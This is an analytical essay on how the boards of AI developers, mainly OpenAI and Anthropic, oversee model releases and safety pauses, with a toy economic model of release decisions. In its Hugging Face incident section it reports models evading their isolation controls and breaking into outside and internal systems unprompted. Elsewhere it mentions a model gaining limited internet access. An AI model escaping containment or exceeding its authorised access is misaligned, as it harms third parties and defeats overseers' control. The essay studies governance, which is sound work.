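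The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The agreement bars the chair from sitting on the company's board but lets the chair attend all board and committee meetings. The chair must also receive everything the board regularly gets and any additional safety information it gets. This access is an advantage over most outside directors, but the chair's information still depends on what executives tell the board. The agreement does not grant a right to question engineers directly or commission tests, although it requires the company to lend the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs.

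Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign in September that the foundation employed anyone to help with this oversight. The committee's members are part-time directors. If the foundation still has no such staff, these directors can stop a model but depend heavily on the employees who built it to explain why they should stop it.

The limits of the committee's approval right are also unclear, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" issues. A new model can do damage before customers see it, for example when employees use it on the company's own systems. The committee's general job covers development and deployment, so it should include internal use. But its explicit power to halt applies to the "release" of models, and OpenAI might use that word only for products.

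OpenAI's published safety rules do not settle this. The Preparedness Framework covers models OpenAI uses internally, but the version in force in September 2026 predated the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The newer Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce with penalties, mostly covers models OpenAI provides to outsiders.

### One group of people on two boards

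The foundation's powers over the company are less reassuring because the two boards overlap. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the foundation's directors dismissed the company's board, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. They would also decide whether the foundation should give up its controlling shares.

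Those directors owe a duty to the mission of the charity on whose board they sit, but as directors of the company they must also consider shareholders' returns on every question outside safety and security. The agreement requires them to take yearly training on the difference between these duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that people in this position would find it hard not to be "dazzled" by the potential profits.

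California and Delaware both required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve on the foundation's board but not the company's. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) sets out Delaware's condition. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote.

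This appears to satisfy Delaware's condition. California's text requires a "current" foundation director, which a strict reader could take to mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Either way, two directors can't outvote the rest of the foundation's board. The appointment adds more to the board's expertise than to its voting power, since Christiano and Kolter can both judge a technical argument about a model without relying on executives to interpret it.

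The committee's power depends on the same board. The foundation's directors defined that power in a September 2024 resolution, which they could rewrite. They must notify the attorney general before making a material change, but the agreement doesn't explicitly require his approval. A chief executive who wanted to weaken the committee would therefore need to persuade that board, and most of its members also answer for the company's commercial results.

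The definition of independence leaves room for business ties too. OpenAI's board decides which of its own directors have a relationship that could compromise their judgment. Two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Such ties often pass the stock exchanges' tests as well. Under the NYSE's 2% limit, an executive of a business with $20 billion in revenue could count as an independent director of a company that the business pays up to $400 million a year.

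### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other four developers are part of much larger companies, whose boards oversee advertising, software or rockets as well as AI. The voting figures here are from 2025 unless stated otherwise, and they change slightly as holders sell or donate shares.

Alphabet owns Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together control just over half the votes, so they can elect or remove the whole board if they agree. About seven in ten directors are independent. Alphabet has no board committee specifically for AI safety. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework leaves the response to dangerous capabilities to internal councils of executives and staff, so an outside director would have to ask the board to consider a release decision.

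At Meta, which develops the Llama and Muse models, Mark Zuckerberg alone has about 61% of the votes and is both chief executive and chair. Most of the directors are independent, but Zuckerberg can replace them. However, a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, forced the company to create a privacy committee of independent directors whom only a supermajority vote can remove. The committee has no authority over AI safety as such, but it shows that a regulator can shield some directors from a founder who controls the company.

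Microsoft is the most similar of the four to the companies economists have studied. Each share has one vote, no shareholder holds a tenth of the votes, and every director except the chief executive, Satya Nadella, counts as independent. Shareholders elect the board every year. A committee of outside directors reviews the company's policies on responsible AI, along with environmental and social issues. The committee oversees and advises, but Microsoft has not published any rule that lets it hold back a model.

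SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Before the merger, Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX's shares and had about 79% of the votes, enough to choose every director. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's company law does not govern its board. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, but it gave up that status in 2024, which removed the duty to weigh a public purpose. At the time of the merger, neither company had announced a board committee for AI safety.

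The table compares these arrangements from the point of view of an outside director who wants to stop a release.

| Outside directors | Who elects them | Who can remove them | Can they block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the trust's four seats | The trustees, subject to a possible employee vote on one seat | The trustees, with the same check on that seat | Only by winning a board vote |
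| Anthropic: the third founder-controlled seat | The founders | The founders | Only by winning a board vote |
| OpenAI: company board | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | By winning a board vote |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | Yes, under an explicit written power |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | Page and Brin, if they agree | Only by winning a board vote |
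| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, except on the privacy committee | Only by winning a board vote |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, every year | Shareholders | Only by winning a board vote |
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk | Only by winning a board vote |

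## What have those boards done when safety and speed conflicted?

Outside directors are publicly known to have intervened three times, all at OpenAI. In 2023 they helped dismiss the chief executive, who returned within five days. Their safety committee has also delayed two models, according to its chair's testimony. Executives announced the other known safety delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no public record of a board vote on any of them.

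### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business, and the charity's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Three of its six members worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The outsiders needed at least one insider's vote for a majority.

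Sutskever gave the independent directors the fourth vote. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and removed Brockman as chair.

Sutskever described the preparations in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had relied on what she told him without checking all of it with the others involved. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, in a self-deleting form, because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had considered the removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

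The outside directors therefore learned what they needed from two senior executives. Kim and Lu's explanation of why chief executives like having loyal colleagues predicts this, since those colleagues are best placed to inform the board.

Toner described the directors' complaints in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. She also said Altman had not told directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

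Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives two examples. In late 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, the company's next model. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without that safety board's approval. The outside directors found out because an employee mentioned it to one of them.

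Toner also fell out with Altman over a paper she had co-written, which compared ChatGPT's launch unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. She says he then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Altman has disputed her account.

### How staff and Microsoft reversed it

The directors told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. As a result, they had no permanent successor ready and no detailed explanation for staff. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

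Murati became interim chief executive that Friday, and the board replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

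Late on the Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

The four directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board. But most of OpenAI's value lay in its researchers' skills, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them all within weeks. Once nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, the directors could not keep Altman out without losing the company.

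Many employees had a financial interest in Altman's return, because they expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his removal put that deal in doubt. The board had also given them little evidence that might have changed their minds. Sutskever later testified that the process had been rushed and the board was inexperienced. A better-prepared board might have lasted longer, but it would still have faced Microsoft's offer.

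The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the episode. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

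This counts against the popular story that a cautious board tried to stop a dangerous technology. However, Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Trust and safety are also hard to separate when directors' distrust extends to what the chief executive tells them about safety approvals. The most defensible reading is that the directors acted out of concern for their ability to supervise releases, and that no particular release was at stake.

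### What the safety committee has stopped

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. The two had led its research on controlling very capable AI, and Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Altman was one of the committee's first members, along with Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

In September 2024 Altman left OpenAI's safety committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became chair. OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight committee of the board with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

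Outsiders know very little about how the committee has used its authority. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He has also testified that it formally delayed two models, which is the best evidence that it does more than receive reports. But those delays could have lasted two days or two months, and management might have wanted them anyway.

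Some announced delays show no sign of the committee's involvement. In July 2025 Altman said OpenAI was delaying a model that anyone could download once it was released. He said staff needed to run more safety tests because the company couldn't recall the model once it was out. He didn't mention the committee, and there is no public record of a vote. OpenAI released the model the following month.

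*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, says the committee "technically exists on paper". That is too harsh if the two delays were real. Its stronger criticism concerns conflicts of interest. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares. D'Angelo was an outside director when he voted to dismiss Altman, and he was a founding member of the safety committee. Even the directors with the longest record of resisting management can therefore have a personal financial stake in the company's expansion.

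### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to test how well they could hack, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

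No outside director is known to have considered the test beforehand. The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but the test was an internal experiment, so the most serious safety failure in OpenAI's history happened at the stage where the committee's authority was least clear.

A second problem arose within weeks. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August the company said it had paused some of its AI training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was OpenAI's first pause in development over safety, and that the framework had committed the company to pausing at that level until it had worked out further safeguards.

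The decision therefore came partly from a rule OpenAI wrote before it had a model this capable. Executives still had to judge whether the rule applied and how long the pause should last, and employees were urging caution. There is no public record that the board or its committee voted on the pause.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Whoever controls the rewrite has more influence over future pauses than anyone who votes on a single pause. It isn't publicly known how much the committee was involved in the rewrite.

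On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. It had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model within days, with stronger safeguards. The committee had the final say on the release, according to a Chinese news report, CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

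Astra is the clearest test so far of how the committee handles a model that is both dangerous and valuable. The committee did not stop the release, though it may have delayed it briefly. Outsiders can't tell whether it insisted on some of the safeguards or accepted management's plan unchanged, because OpenAI has not published a vote. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by 10 September, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his position.

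### A dispute about who assesses the danger

Part-time directors need staff to tell them what a model can do. OpenAI's preparedness team had done much of that work, assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and that the company described the change as streamlining before its initial public offering.

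OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed and that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior people in existing teams each handle one kind of danger, but they disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

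*OpenAI Report Card* dates the change to just before the Hugging Face attack, which would make it a possible cause. By the Financial Times's dates, the change came after the attack and so could not have caused it.

For outside directors, the label matters less than whether someone below the chief executive still assesses all the risks together. A committee that hears about hacking and biology separately could approve a model whose risks look tolerable in each area but not when combined. California's agreement with OpenAI requires the company to lend its foundation the staff the foundation reasonably needs, which gives the committee grounds to object if the change leaves it less informed. The public record does not show whether the committee was consulted about the change or objected to it.

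### September: a new director, another pause and a delayed model

Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He also wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results it can verify from outside.

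Few new directors have been as blunt as Christiano about the company they were joining. His appointment is also the clearest case of a government changing who sits on one of these boards, since it met a condition that California and Delaware set in 2025. The foundation filled the seat during the uproar over the summer's incidents.

Two days later Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival developers at a staff meeting. The discussion followed resignations and public warnings from researchers. At the time, OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra, its newest model, exceeded the computing power it could supply.

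OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. He was referring to OpenAI acting independently of its rivals, and it is unclear from the remark whether its outside directors had any part in slowing it down.

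On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model, because its researchers had concerns. Jain said the update "didn't quite meet the bar". According to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the new version was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

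Here staff raised the objection and management publicly accepted it. Outside pressure was also strong, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. There is no public record of a committee vote. This could have been one of the two delays Kolter described in his testimony only if he testified after the decision, and no public evidence links it to either delay.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

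In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it.

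Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, an employee safety group and an advisory council because these bodies oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press. Korbak had tried to follow rules that the company was still writing during the investigation, and Balesni had worked "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives.

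They also gave an innocent explanation for one apparent breach. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruitment and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

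Outsiders can't settle this from the two statements. The researchers have an interest in their version being believed, and a company may have good reasons to protect confidential information even from people with good motives. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation.

But the dispute matters to the board whoever is right. Balesni's account suggests that some directors talked to safety staff directly, which would make them less dependent on the chief executive for information. The letter also mentions rumours about the sharing of a "board-level memo", though the three say OpenAI never accused them of that. If employees conclude that contact with directors can get them fired, directors will hear less, even if the company never intended that.

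There is no public record of the committee investigating the dismissals or replying to the letter. OpenAI did some of what the researchers asked. They had urged it to keep a promise, made before their dismissal, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations had begun this work. Directors may have insisted on this, but it's weak evidence of their influence because Altman had already promised it publicly in September.

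### Anthropic's delay

In August 2026 Anthropic saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company cited a risk report which argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic said those safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop.

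Anthropic's chief executive changed course within a month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies had to improve their models' abilities more slowly. One reason he gave was AI's rapid progress since about the summer.

Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei had proposed slowing a race his own company was winning. A general slowdown can benefit the leader by keeping rivals from catching up. But a company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead, so the next step is more persuasive than the essay.

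On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei (2026) also announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

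The delay puts Anthropic at some disadvantage, but may not slow AI much. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and therefore much of its research, while the large training run is delayed.

Amodei did not identify who made the decision. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote only that "we recently decided" to demand better alignment and security before training the next models. "We" could mean Amodei and his fellow executives, the founders or the full board. There is no public record of the directors voting on the training delay or the release pause, or of any request from the Long-Term Benefit Trust about either.

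The directors may have been involved in setting the new, higher standard. If the company wrote it into its safety rules, and the board still has to approve changes to those rules as it did in 2025, the directors voted on it. If executives chose to exceed the existing rules without changing them, they needed no vote. Amodei and his sister both sit on the board, so the company could also have discussed the delay with directors informally, without recording a decision.

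### How often outsiders changed a decision

The table sorts the main events by who visibly made the decision. "None" means that no vote or request by outside directors is public.

| Event | Who visibly decided | Public evidence of outside directors' part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, November 2023 | Three outside directors and one inside director | A board vote |
| Altman returns, November 2023 | The board, under pressure from staff and Microsoft | Directors gave way, and two of the three outsiders left |
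| OpenAI delays two models, dates not public | The Safety and Security Committee | Its chair's testimony |
| OpenAI delays a downloadable model, July 2025 | Management | None |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Management, under its own framework | None |
| OpenAI releases Astra, September 2026 | Management | The committee could have stopped it |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | Management | None |
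| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Management, after researchers objected | None |
| Anthropic delays training and pauses general releases, November 2026 | "We", in the chief executive's words | None |

Employees also visibly changed two decisions. They brought Altman back in 2023, and their objections delayed a model in 2026. Their influence can favour either speed or safety, depending on what most of them want. Governments mostly acted after incidents had happened. California opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies about their safety incidents.

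The absence of known board votes is weak evidence about what directors did. Companies don't have to publish board minutes, and a chief executive who delays a model after a difficult conversation with directors has good reason to call the delay voluntary. Strict directors may also leave little evidence of their influence because managers don't bring them plans the directors would refuse, as Jiang and colleagues suggested of Chinese boards.

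A lack of reported interventions can be weak evidence that a board is idle. Suppose, hypothetically, that an active board forces a change in 40% of releases and the public hears about one in ten of those changes. Each release then has a 4% chance (0.4 × 0.1) of producing a visible intervention, and the chance of hearing about none over ten releases is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. With an idle board, that chance is 100%. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of board equally likely should, after ten releases with no reported intervention, put the chance that the board is idle at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.66), or about 60%.

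No outside director at either company is known to have resigned or objected publicly over a release in 2026. A director who lost an argument over a dangerous release might have done so, so their silence suggests that they were broadly content with management's decisions or thought they could do more by staying.

The evidence also tends to become public late. The public learned Toner's reasons six months after the dismissal, and the details of Sutskever's memo only after he testified nearly two years later. The votes and arguments of 2026, if there were any, may take as long to come out.

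## Does the evidence from listed companies carry over to AI releases?

Some of the evidence carries over, but not to the most serious risks. Researchers used the 2003 listing rules to measure what happens when independent directors make managers serve shareholders better. A dangerous AI model also creates a conflict between shareholders and the public, because shareholders would pay for only part of the harm and might prefer to take the risk. An independent director who answers to shareholders has little reason to object to its release.

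Guo and Wang's explanation for the fall in workplace injuries has the same limit. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that independent directors depend more than other directors on shareholders' approval for their careers, so they move safety spending towards the level that suits shareholders. Workers benefited mainly at companies whose large shareholders cared about worker safety.

### One release, decided three ways

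This example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars. A company has finished a new model and could delay its release for more testing. The delay would cost the company *F* = 100 in profit and prevent *H* = 1,000 in total expected harm. The company would bear a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Its chief executive cares about the company's money but would also personally gain *b* = 50 from an early release, perhaps through a bonus or the prestige of being first.

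- The chief executive delays the model only if *sH* > *F* + *b*, so the company's part of the harm must exceed 150.
- A board that serves shareholders delays it if *sH* > *F*, so the company's part must exceed 100.
- A board that serves the public delays it if *H* > *F*, which holds here whatever the company's part.

| Company's share of the harm | Harm the company bears | Chief executive | Board serving shareholders | Board serving the public |
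|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Releases | Releases | Delays |
| 12% | 120 | Releases | Delays | Delays |
| 20% | 200 | Delays | Delays | Delays |

Ordinary independence changes the release decision when the company bears 12% of the harm, but not when it bears 5% or 20%. At 5%, even directors who serve shareholders perfectly approve the release. At 20%, the chief executive would have waited anyway.

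A board that serves shareholders matters only if *s* lies between *F*/*H* and (*F* + *b*)/*H*, which is between 10% and 15% here. That range is *b*/*H* wide, so it shrinks as the expected harm grows. If the expected harm were 10,000 and all else stayed the same, the range would run from 1% to 1.5%. When the expected harm is much larger than the chief executive's personal gain, executives and shareholders will nearly always agree to wait if the company would pay a meaningful share of the harm, and to release if it would not.

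Shareholders would probably bear only a small share of the damage from the worst accidents, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, they would bear at most 5% of it.

History suggests that the real share is often lower than that ceiling. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, rejects as "nonsense" the claim that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims. He lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol among the harmful products that companies sold for profit. Shareholders often earned back more than their whole investment from companies that never paid for all the damage.

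Strine's main remedy is to raise *s*. Under this proposal, companies whose AI harms people would, at least at first, have to pay even if the victims couldn't prove carelessness, and they couldn't defend themselves by saying they didn't understand the technology. Investors would pay for any damage the company couldn't cover. In the example, a law that raised the company's share from 5% to 12% would give independent directors a reason to delay the model. A law that raised it to 20% would make the chief executive delay it too, so the board's independence would no longer matter.

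Shareholders would also live with the consequences of an AI disaster, so a board might serve them best by being careful. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that companies should pursue shareholders' overall welfare, not just a high share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes why they think companies rarely do this, a problem they call "amoral drift". For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who want to keep control therefore have the company pollute before a bidder can take over.

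No bidder could take over Anthropic this way, because the founders hold most of the general votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. But small shareholders at other companies have the same weak sense of responsibility, and large funds often vote on their behalf. Strine argues that those funds' incentives push them towards short-term profit, even though the people whose savings they manage would suffer from the harm.

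### When the chief executive is the cautious one

Independent directors can also speed up a release. Suppose waiting would lose the company 100 in profit, and the chief executive, who worries about safety more than shareholders do, would feel a personal loss of 50 from releasing early. The chief executive then delays whenever the company would bear more than 50 of the harm. If the company's share is 8%, it would bear 80, so the chief executive wants to wait. A board that serves shareholders compares only the 80 with the 100 and tells the chief executive to release the model.

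Guo and Wang accept that independent directors could in principle make workplaces either safer or more dangerous, because managers may spend too little or too much on safety from the shareholders' point of view. In their data, the main problem was too little spending.

That finding may not hold at companies founded by people who were already worried about AI. When Anthropic delayed its training run in November, ordinary investors could not have outvoted the founders. A conventional board, elected every year by those investors, might have refused to wait six weeks, but no such board had to make that decision.

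Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Missing the target raises *F*, because a company that has disappointed investors loses more by disappointing them again. A founder who controls the votes can bear that loss more easily than a chief executive whom shareholders can replace. Adding ordinary independent directors to an AI company could therefore slow it down or speed it up, depending on whether its executives lean toward speed or caution.

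### Can outsiders judge the danger?

Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors improve performance when a company is easy to learn about and reduce it when the company is hard to learn about. AI developers seem to be clearly in the second group. Few people can read a technical evaluation of a new model and tell what is missing, and most outside directors on these boards come from business, finance or government.

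However, insiders don't know some of what outside directors don't know either, and information cost covers only what insiders already know. In July 2026 OpenAI's own engineers had not built controls strong enough to keep its models away from Hugging Face's systems. Insiders have no advantage on questions nobody can answer yet, and an outside director can ask for another test as easily as an executive can. But executives still decide what to test first and who sees the results.

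A company can also use a contract to make it easier for outsiders to get information. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote in a 2023 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The independent directors in the studies had no such agreement. However, this right helps the trustees only if they know what to ask for, and they include a public-health executive and a former central banker but nobody who has built AI models.

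The evidence on companies whose information outsiders struggle to get is therefore a warning about AI company directors who have neither expertise nor their own sources. It is weaker evidence about directors such as Kolter and Christiano, who have spent their careers in AI. The American studies include few such people, because the listing rules never required technical knowledge.

### When rivals release anyway

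Competition raises the cost of waiting, *F*, because customers who want the best model move to whoever has it. If *F* rises from 100 to 250, a board that serves shareholders releases the model in every row of the table, even when the company bears 20% of the harm. A board that serves the public would still wait, because the total harm of 1,000 exceeds the 250 cost of waiting.

Rivals can also make waiting less useful. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, a delay might prevent only a tenth of the harm, or 100. That is less than 250, so even directors who care only about the public may decide that waiting achieves too little.

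The directors should be careful with that argument, because some of the 250 is sales that move to a rival, which are the rival's gain and not a loss to the public. If the public as a whole loses only 50 from the delay, preventing 100 of harm is still worth it. They would then have to weigh the damage to their own company's position, including any influence it has over how others behave.

Anthropic's founders put great weight on that influence. According to the trust's lawyers, they believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. A trustee or director who accepts this has a public-spirited reason to release a model that a rival might otherwise overtake. The belief may be correct, but it also suits the company's commercial interests, so outsiders have reason to check what the company did with its influence after earlier releases.

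Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, expect careful boards at one or two companies to do little good, because rivals without such boards will rush to take the business those companies give up. This assumes rivals are close behind. If the nearest rival needs three more months to build an equally dangerous model, a leader that delays its release by six weeks loses few customers and prevents all of the harm that would have happened in that time. Their argument mostly holds if the rival is only a week behind.

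A board's decision can also depend on what it expects a rival to do. Suppose two companies each face the 5% case, so each would bear 50 of the harm from its own release. Waiting costs a company 100 if the other releases and 40 if the other also waits, including the lost chance to jump ahead. Each board, serving its own shareholders, will wait if it expects the other to wait and release if it expects the other to release, so the same directors with the same duties could do either. If jumping ahead were worth more than 50, both would release regardless of what they expected, and only an enforceable agreement or a law would stop them.

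A board can commit only its own company. Strine compares the situation to a football match with a poor referee, where by the second half even the cleanest players foul to survive.

The studies of listed companies provide little evidence about AI releases. Guo and Wang argue that competition already limits neglect of safety. This is true of injuries that cost the company money, but when other people bear nearly all of the harm, a company that spends money to prevent it is at a competitive disadvantage.

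### Staff and suppliers who can leave

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited shareholders' power over the board but left themselves exposed to pressure from other groups that want profit just as much. Both gave large stakes in future profits to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and says they can also cripple the company by leaving.

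OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose in 2023. Investors valued the company at $29 billion that year, and a share sale completed in February 2024 valued it at $80 billion or more. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The directors who had dismissed Altman gave way with both staff and Microsoft against them.

This pressure affects even a board that serves the public. If staff would leave over a delay, the directors must add the harm from losing them to *F*. If the departures destroyed the company, the directors would also lose their influence over every later model. They might sensibly accept one risky release to keep that influence, and then face the same choice at the next release.

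Still, the dismissal is an extreme case because it surprised staff just before many of them expected to sell shares. The 2026 pauses, which some staff had asked for, led to no known revolt.

Investors can put less financial pressure on a company by leaving once it is listed. Before then, it may need the same few backers to invest again next year. Shareholders who leave a listed company sell their shares to someone else, which takes no money out of the business. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from its share sale and the private placement alongside it. That money gives its directors some room until the company needs to raise more.

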